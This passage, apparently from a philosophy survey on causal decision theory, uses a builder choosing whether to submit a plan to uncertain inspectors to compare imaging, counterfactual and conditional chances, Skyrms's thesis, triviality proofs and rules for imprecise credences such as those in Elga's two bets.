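Suppose the builder has a credence of 0.6 that the strict inspector is away today. If he is away, the plan would go to the lenient inspector, and the chance of rejection would be 0.3. She has a credence of 0.4 that both are at work, in which case nothing settles who would get the plan.

The lower bound on rejection is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The lower bound on approval is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the upper bound on rejection is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. Submitting is worth 100 × (1 − r), where r is the probability of rejection, so it is worth between 42 and 82. The old plan is worth 50, which falls inside this interval, so she cannot tell from the bounds which option is better.

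An upper limit of 82 is too high, however. Even if the builder were certain that the lenient inspector would get the plan, submitting it would be worth only 70. Joyce's bounds allow 82 because they let the probability of approval take any value, even 1, when the chance is unsettled, although neither inspector is certain to approve anything.

In the original story, the builder is certain that the chance is unsettled, so the bounds on rejection are 0 and 1, and submitting is worth anything from 0 to 100. Yet the chance of rejection is either 0.3 or 0.8 in all the closest worlds. The bounds don't reflect this because they use only counterfactuals that give an exact chance, and all of those are false here. But "If she submitted the plan, the chance of rejection would be at least 0.3 and at most 0.8" is true, because the chance is within that range in every closest world. Lewis could likewise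 say that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would have been either French or Italian.

We can use counterfactuals about ranges to narrow the bounds. For each way things might actually be, we find the lowest and highest chances of rejection in the closest worlds where the builder submits. We then average the lowest chances, weighted by her credences, and do the same with the highest. In the original story the bounds are simply 0.3 and 0.8. If the strict inspector may be away, they are

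0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.30

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50

| What the builder believes | Rejection, exact chances only | Value of submitting | Rejection, using ranges | Value of submitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance certainly settled at 0.3 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.3 | 70 |
| Credence 0.6 that it is settled at 0.3, 0.4 that it is unsettled | 0.18 to 0.58 | 42 to 82 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 50 to 70 |
| Chance certainly unsettled | 0 to 1 | 0 to 100 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 20 to 70 |

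For the builder who thinks the strict inspector may be away, submitting is now worth at least as much as the old plan, and worth more unless she gives the strict inspector all the weight in the unsettled possibility. Besides Joyce's inequality, the narrower bounds require that an imaging function give weight only to the closest worlds and follow the chances within those worlds. Both requirements fit Joyce's view that supposing an act means departing from actuality as little as possible. But they do not settle the original case, where 50 still lies between 20 and 70.

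### Weighting the closest worlds by credence

The builder needs to divide the weight among the closest worlds to assign a single value to submitting. In 1999 Joyce suggested dividing it equally. He thought the weights should reflect how similar the worlds are, not how likely the agent thinks they are.

The result of weighting possibilities equally depends on which possibilities we count. If the builder counts inspectors, each gets a weight of 0.5, and submitting is worth 45. If she instead counts the ten minutes in which the plan might arrive, and it would go to the strict inspector in three of them, he gets a weight of 0.3, and submitting is worth 55. She can't determine which answer is right by counting possible worlds, because they can differ in endlessly many further details.

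Joyce later gave up equal weights for a different reason. In *Causal reasoning and backtracking* (2009), he quoted his earlier remarks and wrote "I wish I had those lines back". Someone who supposes an act may find several worlds equally close, but she already considers some of them more likely than others. Supposing the act gives her no reason to ignore this, so she should divide the weight in proportion to her existing credences. Joyce called this "Bayesianized" imaging.

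The change affects a result of Peter Gärdenfors, who had proved that imaging preserves mixtures. This means that if one person's credences are halfway between two other people's, they will still be halfway after all three suppose the same act. Joyce noticed that the proof assumes the weights do not depend on anyone's credences. Without that assumption, we can no longer follow Sobel in thinking of the weights as tendencies in the world that hold whatever the agent believes.

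In a footnote, Gallow gives a similar construction that also uses chances. For each world v, let v_A be the proposition that is true in exactly the closest worlds to v where the agent does A. Then

I(v,A)(C) = Σ P(w | v_A) × Ch_w(C)

The sum runs over worlds w, and Ch_w(C) is the chance of C in w. We average the chance of the outcome across the closest worlds, weighting each world by the agent's credence in it given that one of the closest worlds is actual. If the closest worlds agree about the chance, the average is that chance, so the construction always satisfies Joyce's bounds. It also satisfies the narrower bounds, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged.

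In the original inspector case, the builder needs only her credence that the strict inspector will get the plan, given that she submits it. As before, submitting is worth 45 if that credence is 0.5 and 55 if it is 0.3. Lewis's rule without the subsidiary thesis would give the same values.

This explains what the weights are credences about. If she keeps her old plan, there is no fact about which inspector would have received the new one. But if she does submit it, one of them will open it, and she can have a credence about that now. She still has no evidence for one credence over another. Two builders who knew the same facts could have credences of 0.5 and 0.3 and make opposite choices, and neither would have made a mistake by Joyce's standard.

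### Whether evidential reasoning comes back in

These weights are conditional credences, which led evidential decision theorists to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Causal and evidential decision theory coincide when the closest worlds where the agent does A are the same whichever world is actual, and include every world where she does A. P_A is then her ordinary credence conditional on A.

Closeness prevents this in Newcomb's problem. The closest worlds where the agent takes only the opaque box all match the actual world in whether that box contains the million. So P_A(million) equals her present credence that the million is there, however reliable the predictor is. Her conditional credences divide the weight only among worlds that agree about the box's contents, so any evidence her choice provides about those contents does not affect P_A(million).

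The danger comes from treating worlds as equally close when they differ in something the act would not influence. Judea Pearl gives an example in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* of a town with three restaurants. Taxi drivers take 80% of visitors to the first and 10% to each of the others. If some visitors told their driver to avoid the first restaurant, how likely would they be to end up at the second? If we treat all the remaining journeys as equally close and keep their proportions, the answer is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5.

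But suppose that the third restaurant pays a tenth of the drivers to take everyone there. The other drivers take eight visitors in nine to the first restaurant and the ninth to the second, so the overall proportions are the same. If the visitors told their driver to avoid the first restaurant, a driver paid by the third would still take them to the third, and any other driver would take them to the second. The probability that they would end up at the second is therefore 0.9.

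The answer of 0.5 depends on evidential reasoning. Of the journeys that do not end at the first restaurant, half have a driver paid by the third restaurant. So avoiding the first restaurant is evidence of having such a driver, but giving the instruction would not change who is driving. We get 0.9 by requiring the closest worlds to have the same type of driver as the actual world.

Joyce calls this kind of inference, from an act back to its causes, "backtracking". He thought imaging could exclude it if the agent divided the possibilities finely enough, but that she would need causal knowledge to do so. In his example, a drug seems to make no difference to patients aged 65 or under, since 60% recover with or without it. If we divide the group at 25, the drug appears to harm younger patients (25% recover with it and 67% without) and help older ones (83% and 50%). We cannot tell from the recovery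 figures alone which division to use. The finer one is right if age changes how the drug works, perhaps because younger people have less of the protein that the drug regulates. Otherwise, the contrast is a spurious correlation and the coarser division is better.

The builder could make the same mistake as the visitors. Suppose she does not know whether she is in a confident mood this morning, and has a credence of 0.5 that she is. She also thinks that if she submits the plan, she will probably turn out to have been in a confident mood, with a credence of 0.9. On confident mornings she walks quickly, and her credence that a plan she submitted would reach the strict inspector is 0.3. On other mornings it is 0.7. Her overall credence that the strict inspector will get the plan, given that she submits it, is then

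0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

At this weight, submitting is worth 53, so she would submit. But her mood is already settled, and submitting the plan would not improve it. If she holds the mood fixed, the weight is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Submitting is then worth 45, and she should keep the old plan.

So weighting by credence need not bring back the evidential reasoning that causal decision theorists reject, as long as the closest worlds agree about everything the act would not influence. The complaint in *The Faulty Signal Problem* about Lewis's conditional credences therefore cannot apply to conditional probabilities as such. In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber shows that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities, and that these are conditional probabilities. Whether reasoning with conditional probabilities is evidential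 depends on what we hold fixed before we use them.

Pearl has a different objection, which applies even when we hold the right things fixed. If we set weights in proportion to credence, we assume that someone with fewer options would choose among the remaining ones in the same ratio as before, and a driver might not. Pearl imagines a defender of imaging who replies that anyone who believes the story about the two types of driver should accept 0.9, and that anyone with no such information can do no better than 0.5. A critic answers that the assumption is "utterly ad hoc", and that we should say only that the probability lies between the values for the specific acts. For the builder, this gives an interval from 20 to 70, the same as the counterfactuals about ranges. Pearl also reports Joyce's caveat that defenders of imaging need not apply the formula unless they have enough information to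 determine which worlds are closest, and that they may need a great deal of it.

Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, also use a weighted average. For them, the probability of "if A or B were the case, C would be" is the weighted average of the probability of C over the different ways of making "A or B" true. Such an average helps the builder only if something determines the weights.

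In *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, Bradley (2021) says the agent should use the conditional credence she expects an expert to have instead of her own. The expert reasons faultlessly and is always as well informed about the world as anyone could be at the time. Such an expert would know what was in Newcomb's boxes and what mood the builder was in, and so would learn nothing about either from the choice made in each case. But in the original story, nobody can know which inspector would get the plan, or even the odds. Unless faultless reasoning alone can produce a number, the expert has no more basis than the builder for choosing 0.3 over 0.5.

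## Using the actual conditional chances instead, 1980 to 2014

Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all evaluated an act by what would or might be true if the agent did it. Another approach uses only the chances that already exist. The conditional chance of B given A, written Ch(B | A), is the chance that A and B both happen, divided by the chance that A happens. We can calculate it without knowing which worlds are closest.

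Suppose the builder is about to make up her mind. There is a 12% chance that she will submit the new plan and the strict inspector will get it, a 28% chance that she will submit it and the lenient inspector will get it, and a 60% chance that she will keep the old plan. The conditional chance of rejection, given that she submits, is

(0.12 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.45

Submitting is then worth 55, and she should do it. The chance rejection would have if she submitted is still indeterminate, but the conditional chance is a definite number. The 12% and the 28% are additions to the original story, in which the ways the plan might arrive have no chances.

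### Skyrms's thesis

In 1980 Skyrms proposed a link between conditional chances and counterfactuals. According to his thesis, a person's credence in "if A were done, B would result" should equal the conditional chance of B given A or, if she doesn't know that chance, her expectation of it:

P(A □→ B) = Σ x × P(Ch(B | A) = x)

Bradley (2016), in *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals*, considers a coin that might be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. If you think these are equally likely, your credence that it would land heads if you tossed it should be 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.5.

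Skyrms's thesis differs from the evidential rule, which uses conditional credences. Bradley imagines a canny investor called Jim, who rarely loses money, and a fashionable investment in ostrich farming that looks like a bubble. If we learned that Jim had invested, we would conclude that we were wrong about the bubble, so our credence that he makes money, given that he invests, is high. But we also think that if he were to invest, he would lose money. The thesis gives the same result, because it averages the conditional chances using our present credences about the market, and we think the investment is a bubble.

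If Skyrms's thesis is correct, it repairs Gibbard and Harper's rule U1, which could give approval and rejection no weight at all. For the inspector with a 0.999 chance of approving the plan, the thesis makes the weights 0.999 and 0.001, so submitting is worth 99.9, as it is on Lewis's rule. This agreement may be fairly general. In *The core theory of subjunctive conditionals*, Skyrms (2013) compared using conditional probabilities with using functions that select worlds, and found that both calculate the same quantity.

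### Supposing by the chances

Elstein and Williams give conditional chance a more basic role. They write P_A(B) for a person's credence in B on the causal supposition that she does A, and propose that

P_A(B) = Σ x × P(Ch(B | A) = x)

This formula contains no counterfactuals. It is a rule for how people ought to suppose things, not a definition of supposing, since someone can imagine doing an act without having any concept of chance. People use counterfactuals instead to explain actions. If Sian injured herself by running at a wall and jumping, a friend might explain, "She thought that if she tried to jump the building, she would go right over it." On this view, the friend is reporting what Sian supposed. Her supposition was bad because the conditional chance of success was tiny, and we don't need a theory of counterfactuals to see that.

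Because chances change over time, the rule also has to specify which time's chances to use. Elstein and Williams imagine a boy, Rhodri, locked in a tower with watchful guards. He could have drugged them last night, but he did not. According to yesterday's chances, if he tries to escape today he has probably drugged the guards, so the conditional chance of success is high. Today the guards are alert, and the chance that he will fail if he tries is close to 1. When deciding today whether to try, he should use today's chances.

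In Newcomb's problem too, the recommendation depends on the time at which the chances are taken. Before the predictor acts, the chance that the opaque box will be empty is near 1 conditional on the agent taking both boxes and near 0 conditional on her taking one, which favours taking one box. Once the predictor has acted, the contents are settled, and the chance that the box is empty is the same whichever act we condition on. Elstein and Williams therefore use the chances just before the agent chooses, which favour taking both boxes.

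They count it as an advantage that we can use earlier chances for other purposes. Suppose a companion claims to have heard thunder, and you reply that if she had, you would have heard it too. You are relying on chances from before there could have been any lightning. By the time of the supposed thunder, it was settled that there was none, so she could only have heard it by hallucinating, and you would probably not have shared the hallucination. Lewis took counterfactual chances just after the supposed event, which is too late for this reasoning.

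### The Devil's game

Their main argument against using counterfactuals concerns a game that the Devil offers. Somebody tosses a fair coin N times. If every toss lands heads, the player goes to hell, which is worth −100 to her. Otherwise she gets a prize worth 1. Declining is worth 0. By conditional chance, playing is worth

1 × (1 − 1/2^N) − 100 × 1/2^N = 1 − 101/2^N

With six tosses this is about −0.58, and with seven it is about 0.21, so she should play only if there are at least seven tosses. If hell were worse, she should require more tosses.

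The difficulty for counterfactuals comes from a popular explanation of why ordinary ones are true. If Rhodri dropped a fragile glass on a stone floor, it would break, even though quantum mechanics gives it a minute chance of passing through the floor unharmed. Lewis explained this by saying that worlds with such remarkable accidents are further from ours than worlds without them. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, found the case against Lewis's original account strong. His revised account of closeness still puts freak events in more distant worlds. On either account, if nobody tosses a fair coin a billion times, it is true that the coin would not land heads every time if somebody did.

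Seven heads in a row is not extremely unlikely, so suppose instead that there are 1,000 tosses and that hell is much worse, with a value of −2^1001. By conditional chance, playing is worth about 1 − 2 = −1, so the player should decline. Now suppose that she uses U1 and is certain that she will decline. She is then also certain that if she played, the coin would not land heads every time. She therefore gives hell no weight, so by U1 playing is worth 1 and she should play, however bad hell is.

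If she thinks she might play, she gives hell some weight, but too little. Let c be her credence that she will play. If she plays and every toss lands heads, then it is true that if she played, every toss would land heads. Her credence in that conditional is therefore c/2^1000, and playing is worth about 1 − 2c. U1 recommends playing whenever c is less than a half, because the weight she gives hell is proportional to c.

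Elstein and Williams make the mistake clearer with a second game. The player goes to hell if the coin produces one particular jumbled sequence of heads and tails and some other, nearly certain event also happens. The sequence has the same chance as 1,000 heads, but the other event is not quite certain, so hell is slightly less likely than in the first game. But a jumbled sequence is not a freak event, and nothing makes it true that it would not occur. Someone who used U1 to choose between the games could therefore prefer the first, where hell is more likely. Joyce's imaging rule has the same problem, because his bounds give hell no weight when the player is certain that it would not result.

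### Freak ways of doing an act

Lewis's rule handles the basic game correctly. If the player accepted, there would be a small chance of hell, and his rule counts that chance even if it is also true that she would not go to hell. Elstein and Williams therefore change the game so that the freak event is part of how she accepts.

Suppose she accepts by waving a white flag beside a wall. The Devil will send her to hell if and only if the flag hits the wall and passes straight through it, which has a minute chance of happening. Lewis's rule uses the chances just after she accepts. By then the flag either has gone through the wall or hasn't, so the chance that it did is 1 or 0. If freak events would not happen, that chance is 0 in all of the closest worlds where she accepts, and Lewis's rule gives hell no weight. The conditional chance just before she accepts is tiny but positive, so using it gives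 hell the right weight.

Lewis could not avoid this by using counterfactual chances from before the act. Suppose an act and its outcome each have a 10% chance beforehand, and the act always causes the outcome. Even if the agent acts, the outcome's earlier chance was still only 10%, so it would not show what the act achieves. Conditional chances avoid this problem, because the chance of the outcome given the act is the chance of both (0.1) divided by the chance of the act (0.1), which is 1.

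A defender of counterfactuals can answer both arguments by denying that freak events would not happen. On this view, if Rhodri dropped the glass, it would almost certainly break, but it is not strictly true that it would. Adams said something similar about the butcher who would surely have sold him some beef. Without that theory of closeness, some of the closest worlds where the player accepts contain the freak event, so someone applying Lewis's rule need not ignore it. Elstein and Williams acknowledge this reply, but they answer that anyone who gives it must explain why so many ordinary counterfactuals seem plainly true and show that the replacement theory gives sensible advice.

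The objection therefore counts against Lewis, who combined counterfactual chances with that theory of closeness, but not against everyone who uses such chances. Philosophers still disagree about whether it can be true both that an outcome would have some chance of happening and that it would not happen.

### Why no ordinary conditional fits

If counterfactuals report what people suppose, a person's credence in A □→ B should equal P_A(B). For someone who knows all the chances, P_A(B) should equal Ch(B | A). The Principal Principle also requires her credence in A □→ B to equal the chance that A □→ B is true. So we need

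Ch(A □→ B) = Ch(B | A)

In 1976 Lewis proved that no conditional can satisfy an equation like this one for credences, except in trivial cases. Williams adapted the proof to counterfactuals and chances in 2012. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody will strike a match. The match has a 90% chance of lighting if somebody strikes it and no chance otherwise. According to the equation, "If somebody struck the match, it would light" has a chance of 0.9. Assume that the equation still holds when we update the chances on whether the match lights.

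1. Given that the match lights, the conditional has a chance of Ch(lights | struck and lights) = 1.
2. Given that it does not light, the conditional has a chance of Ch(lights | struck and does not light) = 0.
3. The match has a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of lighting, so the conditional has a chance of 1 × 0.45 + 0 × 0.55 = 0.45.

The conditional cannot have a chance of both 0.9 and 0.45. In general, the proof implies that Ch(B | A) = Ch(B), which would mean that no act makes any outcome more or less likely. The second step is the implausible one. The match may have failed to light only because nobody struck it, so its failure to light is no reason to be sure that it would not have lit if struck.

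Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, has a shorter proof, aimed directly at Skyrms's thesis. Suppose a gambler knows that an untossed coin was fair, so her credence that it would have landed heads is 0.5. If she became certain that it would have landed heads, the thesis would require her to be certain that the conditional chance of heads was 1. But she knows it was 0.5. More generally:

1. Given A □→ B, the thesis requires certainty that Ch(B | A) is 1.
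2. Given that A □→ B is false, it requires certainty that Ch(B | A) is 0.
3. So her credence that Ch(B | A) is 1 must equal her credence in A □→ B.
4. By the thesis, her credence in A □→ B is also the expected value of Ch(B | A). If she had any credence in a chance between 0 and 1, that expected value would be higher than her credence that the chance is 1.

She must therefore be certain that the conditional chance is 1 or 0, which rules out fair coins.

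### Ways out

One response is to deny that counterfactuals are true or false. If they only express suppositions, the chance that they are true is undefined, so the equation never applies to them. Skyrms accepted this. Bradley notes that Skyrms found the proofs convincing enough to present his thesis as an account of how assertable a counterfactual is, not how likely it is to be true.

A less drastic response allows the two quantities to differ. Elstein and Williams suggest that people treat their credences in counterfactuals as if they matched conditional chances. As long as everyone does this, a speaker can use a counterfactual to tell others what she supposes, even if the best theory of counterfactuals shows that the practice is mistaken. The two authors disagree about which response is more promising.

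Schultheis keeps a version of the thesis by making counterfactuals depend on context. When we ask what would have happened if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, we hold fixed some of what we know, such as the events leading up to the shooting. When our information changes, what we hold fixed can change too, and the same words then express a different proposition. Her version of the thesis connects a counterfactual only with the information that people hold fixed in the same context. The gambler's new certainty is about the proposition her words expressed before, so the first step of the proof fails. Wu (2022), in *Counterfactual Triviality and Structural Causal Models*, also thinks that Williams's proof conflates two things, and argues that two of its premises concern different kinds of counterfactual.

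Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, finds a conflict within Williams's assumptions. Williams's proof uses the Principal Principle and assumes that chances can change by updating on what happens. The principle implies that any set of chances must give a chance of 1 to the hypothesis that it is the correct set. But updating never lowers a chance of 1, so the later chances would still give a chance of 1 to the hypothesis that the earlier set is correct. They could not then give a chance of 1 to the hypothesis that they are the correct set, as the principle requires. Lewis's later variant of the principle avoids this conflict, but the proof does not work with it.

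Schwarz also thinks conditional chance is a poor guide for someone who already knows how a chance process turned out. In his example, a cat spends the night in one of two laboratory rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation is 0.99 in the first and 0.98 in the second. In the morning the cat walks out unharmed. The conditional chance of its surviving a night in the second room was 0.02, but your credence that it would have survived there should be much higher, because it may well have been in that room. Someone deciding what to do rarely has information of this kind, though Lewis's soldier did.

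In 2012 Bradley published a way around the formal obstacle that Elstein and Williams single out as very sophisticated. Schwarz groups it with theories that allow basic facts about what would happen, like the facts Suárez believed in. On such a theory, two worlds could differ only in whether an untossed coin would have landed heads. A person could then give half of her credence to each world, and her credence in the conditional would match the chance. Schwarz agrees that this removes the formal obstacle, but he is puzzled about why someone who knows that the coin is fair must divide her credence equally if these facts are logically independent of the chances.

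Which response is right matters less for decisions, because Elstein and Williams calculate the value of an act from P_A(B), and the formula for P_A(B) contains no conditional. If credences in counterfactuals turn out to differ from conditional chances, Elstein and Williams would tell the agent to follow the conditional chances.

### A medicine that is evidence of a disease

That advice can go wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a patient has a certain disease. People who have it take a particular medicine with chance 0.99, and people who don't have it take the medicine with chance 0.01. The chance of disease given the medicine is then

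(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.917

The medicine does not cause the disease, so taking it would not make the patient more likely to be ill. Her credence that she would have the disease if she took the medicine should be 0.1, not 0.917. Suppose having the disease is worth −100 to her and the medicine brings a comfort worth 1. Using the conditional chances, taking the medicine is worth about −91 and refusing it about −0.1, which implies that she should refuse. But taking it would leave her better off by 1 whether she is ill or not.

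The case is adapted from Schwarz's *Subjunctive credence and statistical chance*, which uses the same figures. In his version, which goes back to John Hawthorne and Sarah Moss, the act is a bodily movement that would be fatal to someone with the disease.

Schwarz concludes that 0.917 is the wrong kind of chance. It describes how often the medicine and the disease go together. In the same sense, someone who buys a certain magazine is probably a woman, though buying it has no effect on the buyer's sex. If the patient is healthy, the chance that she has the disease given that she takes the medicine is 0, and if she is ill it is 1. She doesn't know which, but her expectation of this chance is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. This matches Elstein and Williams's advice about Newcomb's problem, which is to use chances that reflect everything already settled when the agent acts.

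Schwarz illustrates a worry about this answer with an ice cube dropped into hot coffee. According to statistical mechanics, the ice will very probably melt. It would not melt under a few rare arrangements of the molecules, and the actual arrangement is as settled as the patient's illness. If we count every settled fact, the chance that the ice would melt is 1 or 0. Followers of Skyrms usually want to say that the chance is high but less than 1, so they have to explain why the hidden state of the coffee does not count when that of the patient does.

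Such cases cast doubt on one of the several principles from which Bradley derives Skyrms's thesis, namely that supposing an act leaves a person's credences about the conditional chances unchanged. Bradley finds this principle attractive but doubts that it always holds. For example, genes that affect the chance of lung cancer might be correlated with smoking. A causal decision theorist still has good reason to insist on the principle here, because taking up smoking would not change anybody's genes.

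The same mistake can arise when an act and another person's response share a cause. Suppose there is only one inspector, and he and the builder trained under the same teacher. The teacher encouraged either boldness or caution, and the builder gives each a credence of 0.5. If the teacher encouraged boldness, the builder submits new plans with chance 0.9 and the inspector rejects them with chance 0.3. If the teacher encouraged caution, she submits with chance 0.1 and he rejects with chance 0.8.

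Among pairs trained in this way, 90% of submissions come from builders with a bold teacher, so inspectors reject 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 35% of them, which would make submitting worth 65. But using that figure would treat the builder's boldness as a way of influencing the inspector's, and their training is over, so submitting a plan now would not make him any bolder. Just before she acts, the conditional chance of rejection is either 0.3 or 0.8, and her expectation of it is 0.55. Submitting is worth 45, so she should keep the old plan.

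### Whether acts have chances

To calculate a conditional chance as a ratio, we divide by the chance that the agent will do the act, so the ratio is undefined if that chance is zero. In Newcomb's problem, the chance of taking both boxes could be zero if the predictor was infallible and had foreseen that the agent would take one box. If free choices have no chances at all, the ratio is undefined for every act. Even keeping the old plan, which is certain to be worth 50, would then have no defined value.

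Treating conditional chances as basic can solve that part of the problem. Bradley and Schultheis both mention theories of probability that define P(B | A) even when A has probability zero. But the builder would still need to know the basic conditional chance that her plan would reach the strict inspector, given that she submits it, and she can't find that out any more than she could find out Sobel's tendencies.

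Schwarz notices a similar gap in physics, where he doubts that there is a defined chance that Marlowe wrote *Hamlet* given that Shakespeare didn't. He suggests that when a conditional chance is missing, a person could use her own credence in B given A and what she takes the chances to be. For the builder, this amounts to Joyce's later view, which allows two builders with the same evidence to make opposite choices.

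Elstein and Williams assume that acts have chances. In their discussion of Newcomb's problem, once a reliable predictor has foreseen that the agent will take one box, there is only a low chance that she will take both. Bradley can agree, because he takes chances to be the judgements of his ideal expert. This expert would give Jim's investment a probability based on the available facts about what Jim wants and believes. On this view, a single free choice can more easily have a chance, since it need not belong to a long series or result from a random physical process.

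In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern suggests that if a person is making a genuine choice, the existing chances cannot push her towards one option. Each option must therefore have the same chance just before she decides. Stern admits that this may seem too strict, because people's genes, upbringing and personality often incline them to choose in certain ways. He leaves open whether the view is true, but thinks its advantages for decision theory count in its favour.

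The medicine case shows one advantage. If the patient is making a genuine choice between taking the medicine and refusing it, each has a chance of 0.5, whether or not she is ill. The chance of disease given the medicine is then

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1

Her choice is no longer evidence about her health, so evidential and causal decision theorists would both advise her to take the medicine. Stern wants the two theories to agree in general. He builds on a proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, who treated choices as interventions from outside the system of causes that the agent is thinking about.

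The proposal implies an odd view of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is reliable, the agent has good evidence that she is not intervening from outside, and so is not making a genuine choice. A defender of the proposal can reply that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices, so she should set aside the possibility that she isn't making one and take both boxes.

On Stern's view, if the builder has two options and is making a genuine choice, there is a 0.5 chance that she will submit the new plan. But she does not choose the inspector, so the requirement of equal chances does not apply to which one receives the plan. The strict inspector's share of that 0.5 could be anything from nearly none to nearly all, so the value of submitting is still somewhere between 20 and 70.

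## Rules for choosing when the value of an act is unsettled, 2010 to 2026

The builder has to choose without weights for the two inspectors unless she adopts a credence of her own, as Joyce's later view allows. Submitting the new plan is worth 20 with the strict inspector and 70 with the lenient one, and keeping the old plan is worth 50.

Philosophers have proposed several rules for choices like this, though few had counterfactual chances in mind. Some were writing about imprecise credences, which cover a range, such as 10% to 80%, instead of a single number. Others were writing about indeterminate facts, such as whether a reddish-orange patch is red.

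### Four rules

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) calls each way of settling an indeterminate matter a sharpening. The builder's case has two sharpenings, one for each inspector.

| Rule | What it permits | Verdict for the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Worst value | The act whose lowest value is highest | Keep |
| Permissive | Any act that is best on at least one sharpening | Either |
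| Dominance | Any act, unless some alternative is better on every sharpening | Either |
| Averaging | The act with the highest weighted average | Submit if the strict inspector's weight is below 0.4, keep if it is above |

The worst-value rule gives a definite answer, but that answer depends only on the worst case. Under this rule, the builder should keep the old plan even if submitting were worth a million with the lenient inspector. The averaging rule is more balanced, but it requires weights she doesn't have.

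The permissive and dominance rules agree here, but can disagree when a compromise is available. Suppose the builder could also submit a more cautious revision, worth 70 if approved. The strict inspector would have a 0.6 chance of approving it, and the lenient one a 0.9 chance.

| | Strict inspector | Lenient inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old plan | 50 | 50 |
| Submit the new plan | 20 | 70 |
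| Submit the cautious revision | 42 | 63 |

The cautious revision is not best with either inspector, so the permissive rule forbids it. The dominance rule allows it, because neither alternative is better with both inspectors. With equal weights, it has the highest average, at 52.5 against 50 and 45 for the alternatives.

Whether the permissive rule allows the cautious revision depends on what we count as a sharpening. If we count every possible credence in the strict inspector, the rule allows the revision, because it is best for credences between about 0.24 and 0.62. If we count only the two inspectors, the rule forbids it. Writers on imprecise credences often include all the intermediate values, but Williams thinks it would be a mistake to add them when the problem comes from indeterminacy. That seems right in the builder's case, at least for the chances themselves, since the chance of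 rejection is either 0.8 or 0.3 in every closest world.

### Elga's two bets

If a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, you have little evidence about whether the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers think that such poor evidence calls for an imprecise credence. Elga (2010) argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people never have one, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on it.

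His argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as the claim that it will rain tomorrow.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |

Someone offers an agent two bets on a proposition H, first A and then immediately B. She knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and does not change her opinion about H in between. If her credence in H is p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p and bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10. An agent with a precise credence refuses A only if p is at least 0.6, and refuses B only if p is at most 0.4, so she never refuses both.

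If her credence instead runs from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A is worth anything from −5 to 12.5, and bet B anything from −7.5 to 10. The permissive rule lets her refuse each of them. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, though accepting both would have guaranteed her 5. Isaac Levi, who defended a rule of this kind, accepted that a rational person might refuse both. Elga finds this absurd, but admits that he has no further argument against someone who disagrees.

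Elga also considers several ways of repairing the rule. One is for the agent to bet as though her credence were the midpoint of its range, here 0.45. But if her evidence is too poor to justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could require her to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. In a later correction, Elga credits Sarah Moss with showing that the midpoint rule is even worse than he had thought, because it can lead to bets that match no precise credence. Suppose there are three inspectors, and the builder's credence that each would get her plan runs from 0 to 1, so the midpoint for each is 0.5. Taking the tickets one at a time, she would value three $100 tickets, one on each inspector, at $150 in total, although only one of them can pay.

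Another repair is to let the agent's credence narrow when she acts, so that refusing bet A leaves her confident enough in H to accept bet B. Elga objects that this changes her opinion without new evidence. By the same rule, someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain.

A third option is for the agent to keep the same credence but plan to accept bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has just refused bet A and must decide whether to accept bet B. In another, nobody ever offered her bet A. Bet B's possible results and her beliefs about the rain are the same in both situations. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept bet B in one and leave her free to refuse it in the other. He makes the same objection to a rule that permits refusing either bet but forbids refusing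 both.

### The worst-value rule with foresight

Elga had included the worst-value rule among those that allow an agent to refuse both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) he withdrew this, acknowledging that Teddy Seidenfeld had pressed the point on him and that Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had explained it independently. An agent who follows the rule and knows that she will go on following it can reason as follows:

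1. If she accepts bet A, she will accept bet B too, because both together bring a certain 5, while A alone could be worth −5.
2. If she refuses bet A, she will refuse bet B, which could be worth −7.5, and will end up with nothing.
3. Since 5 is better than 0, she should accept bet A.

So his argument does not work against the worst-value rule. But under that rule, people should sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin out of sight, and the agent can take a bet that wins 12 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The bet is worth 1, so she would take it. But suppose that she will first hear whether the coin "matches" H, meaning that it landed heads and H is true, or tails and H is false. If she hears that it does, her credence in heads should equal her credence in H, which could be as low as 0.1. At 0.1 the bet is worth −7.8, so she declines it. If she hears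 that it doesn't, her credence in heads could be as low as 0.2, where the bet is worth −5.6, so she declines it again. Either way she would give up a bet worth 1, so under the rule she should pay up to that amount not to hear.

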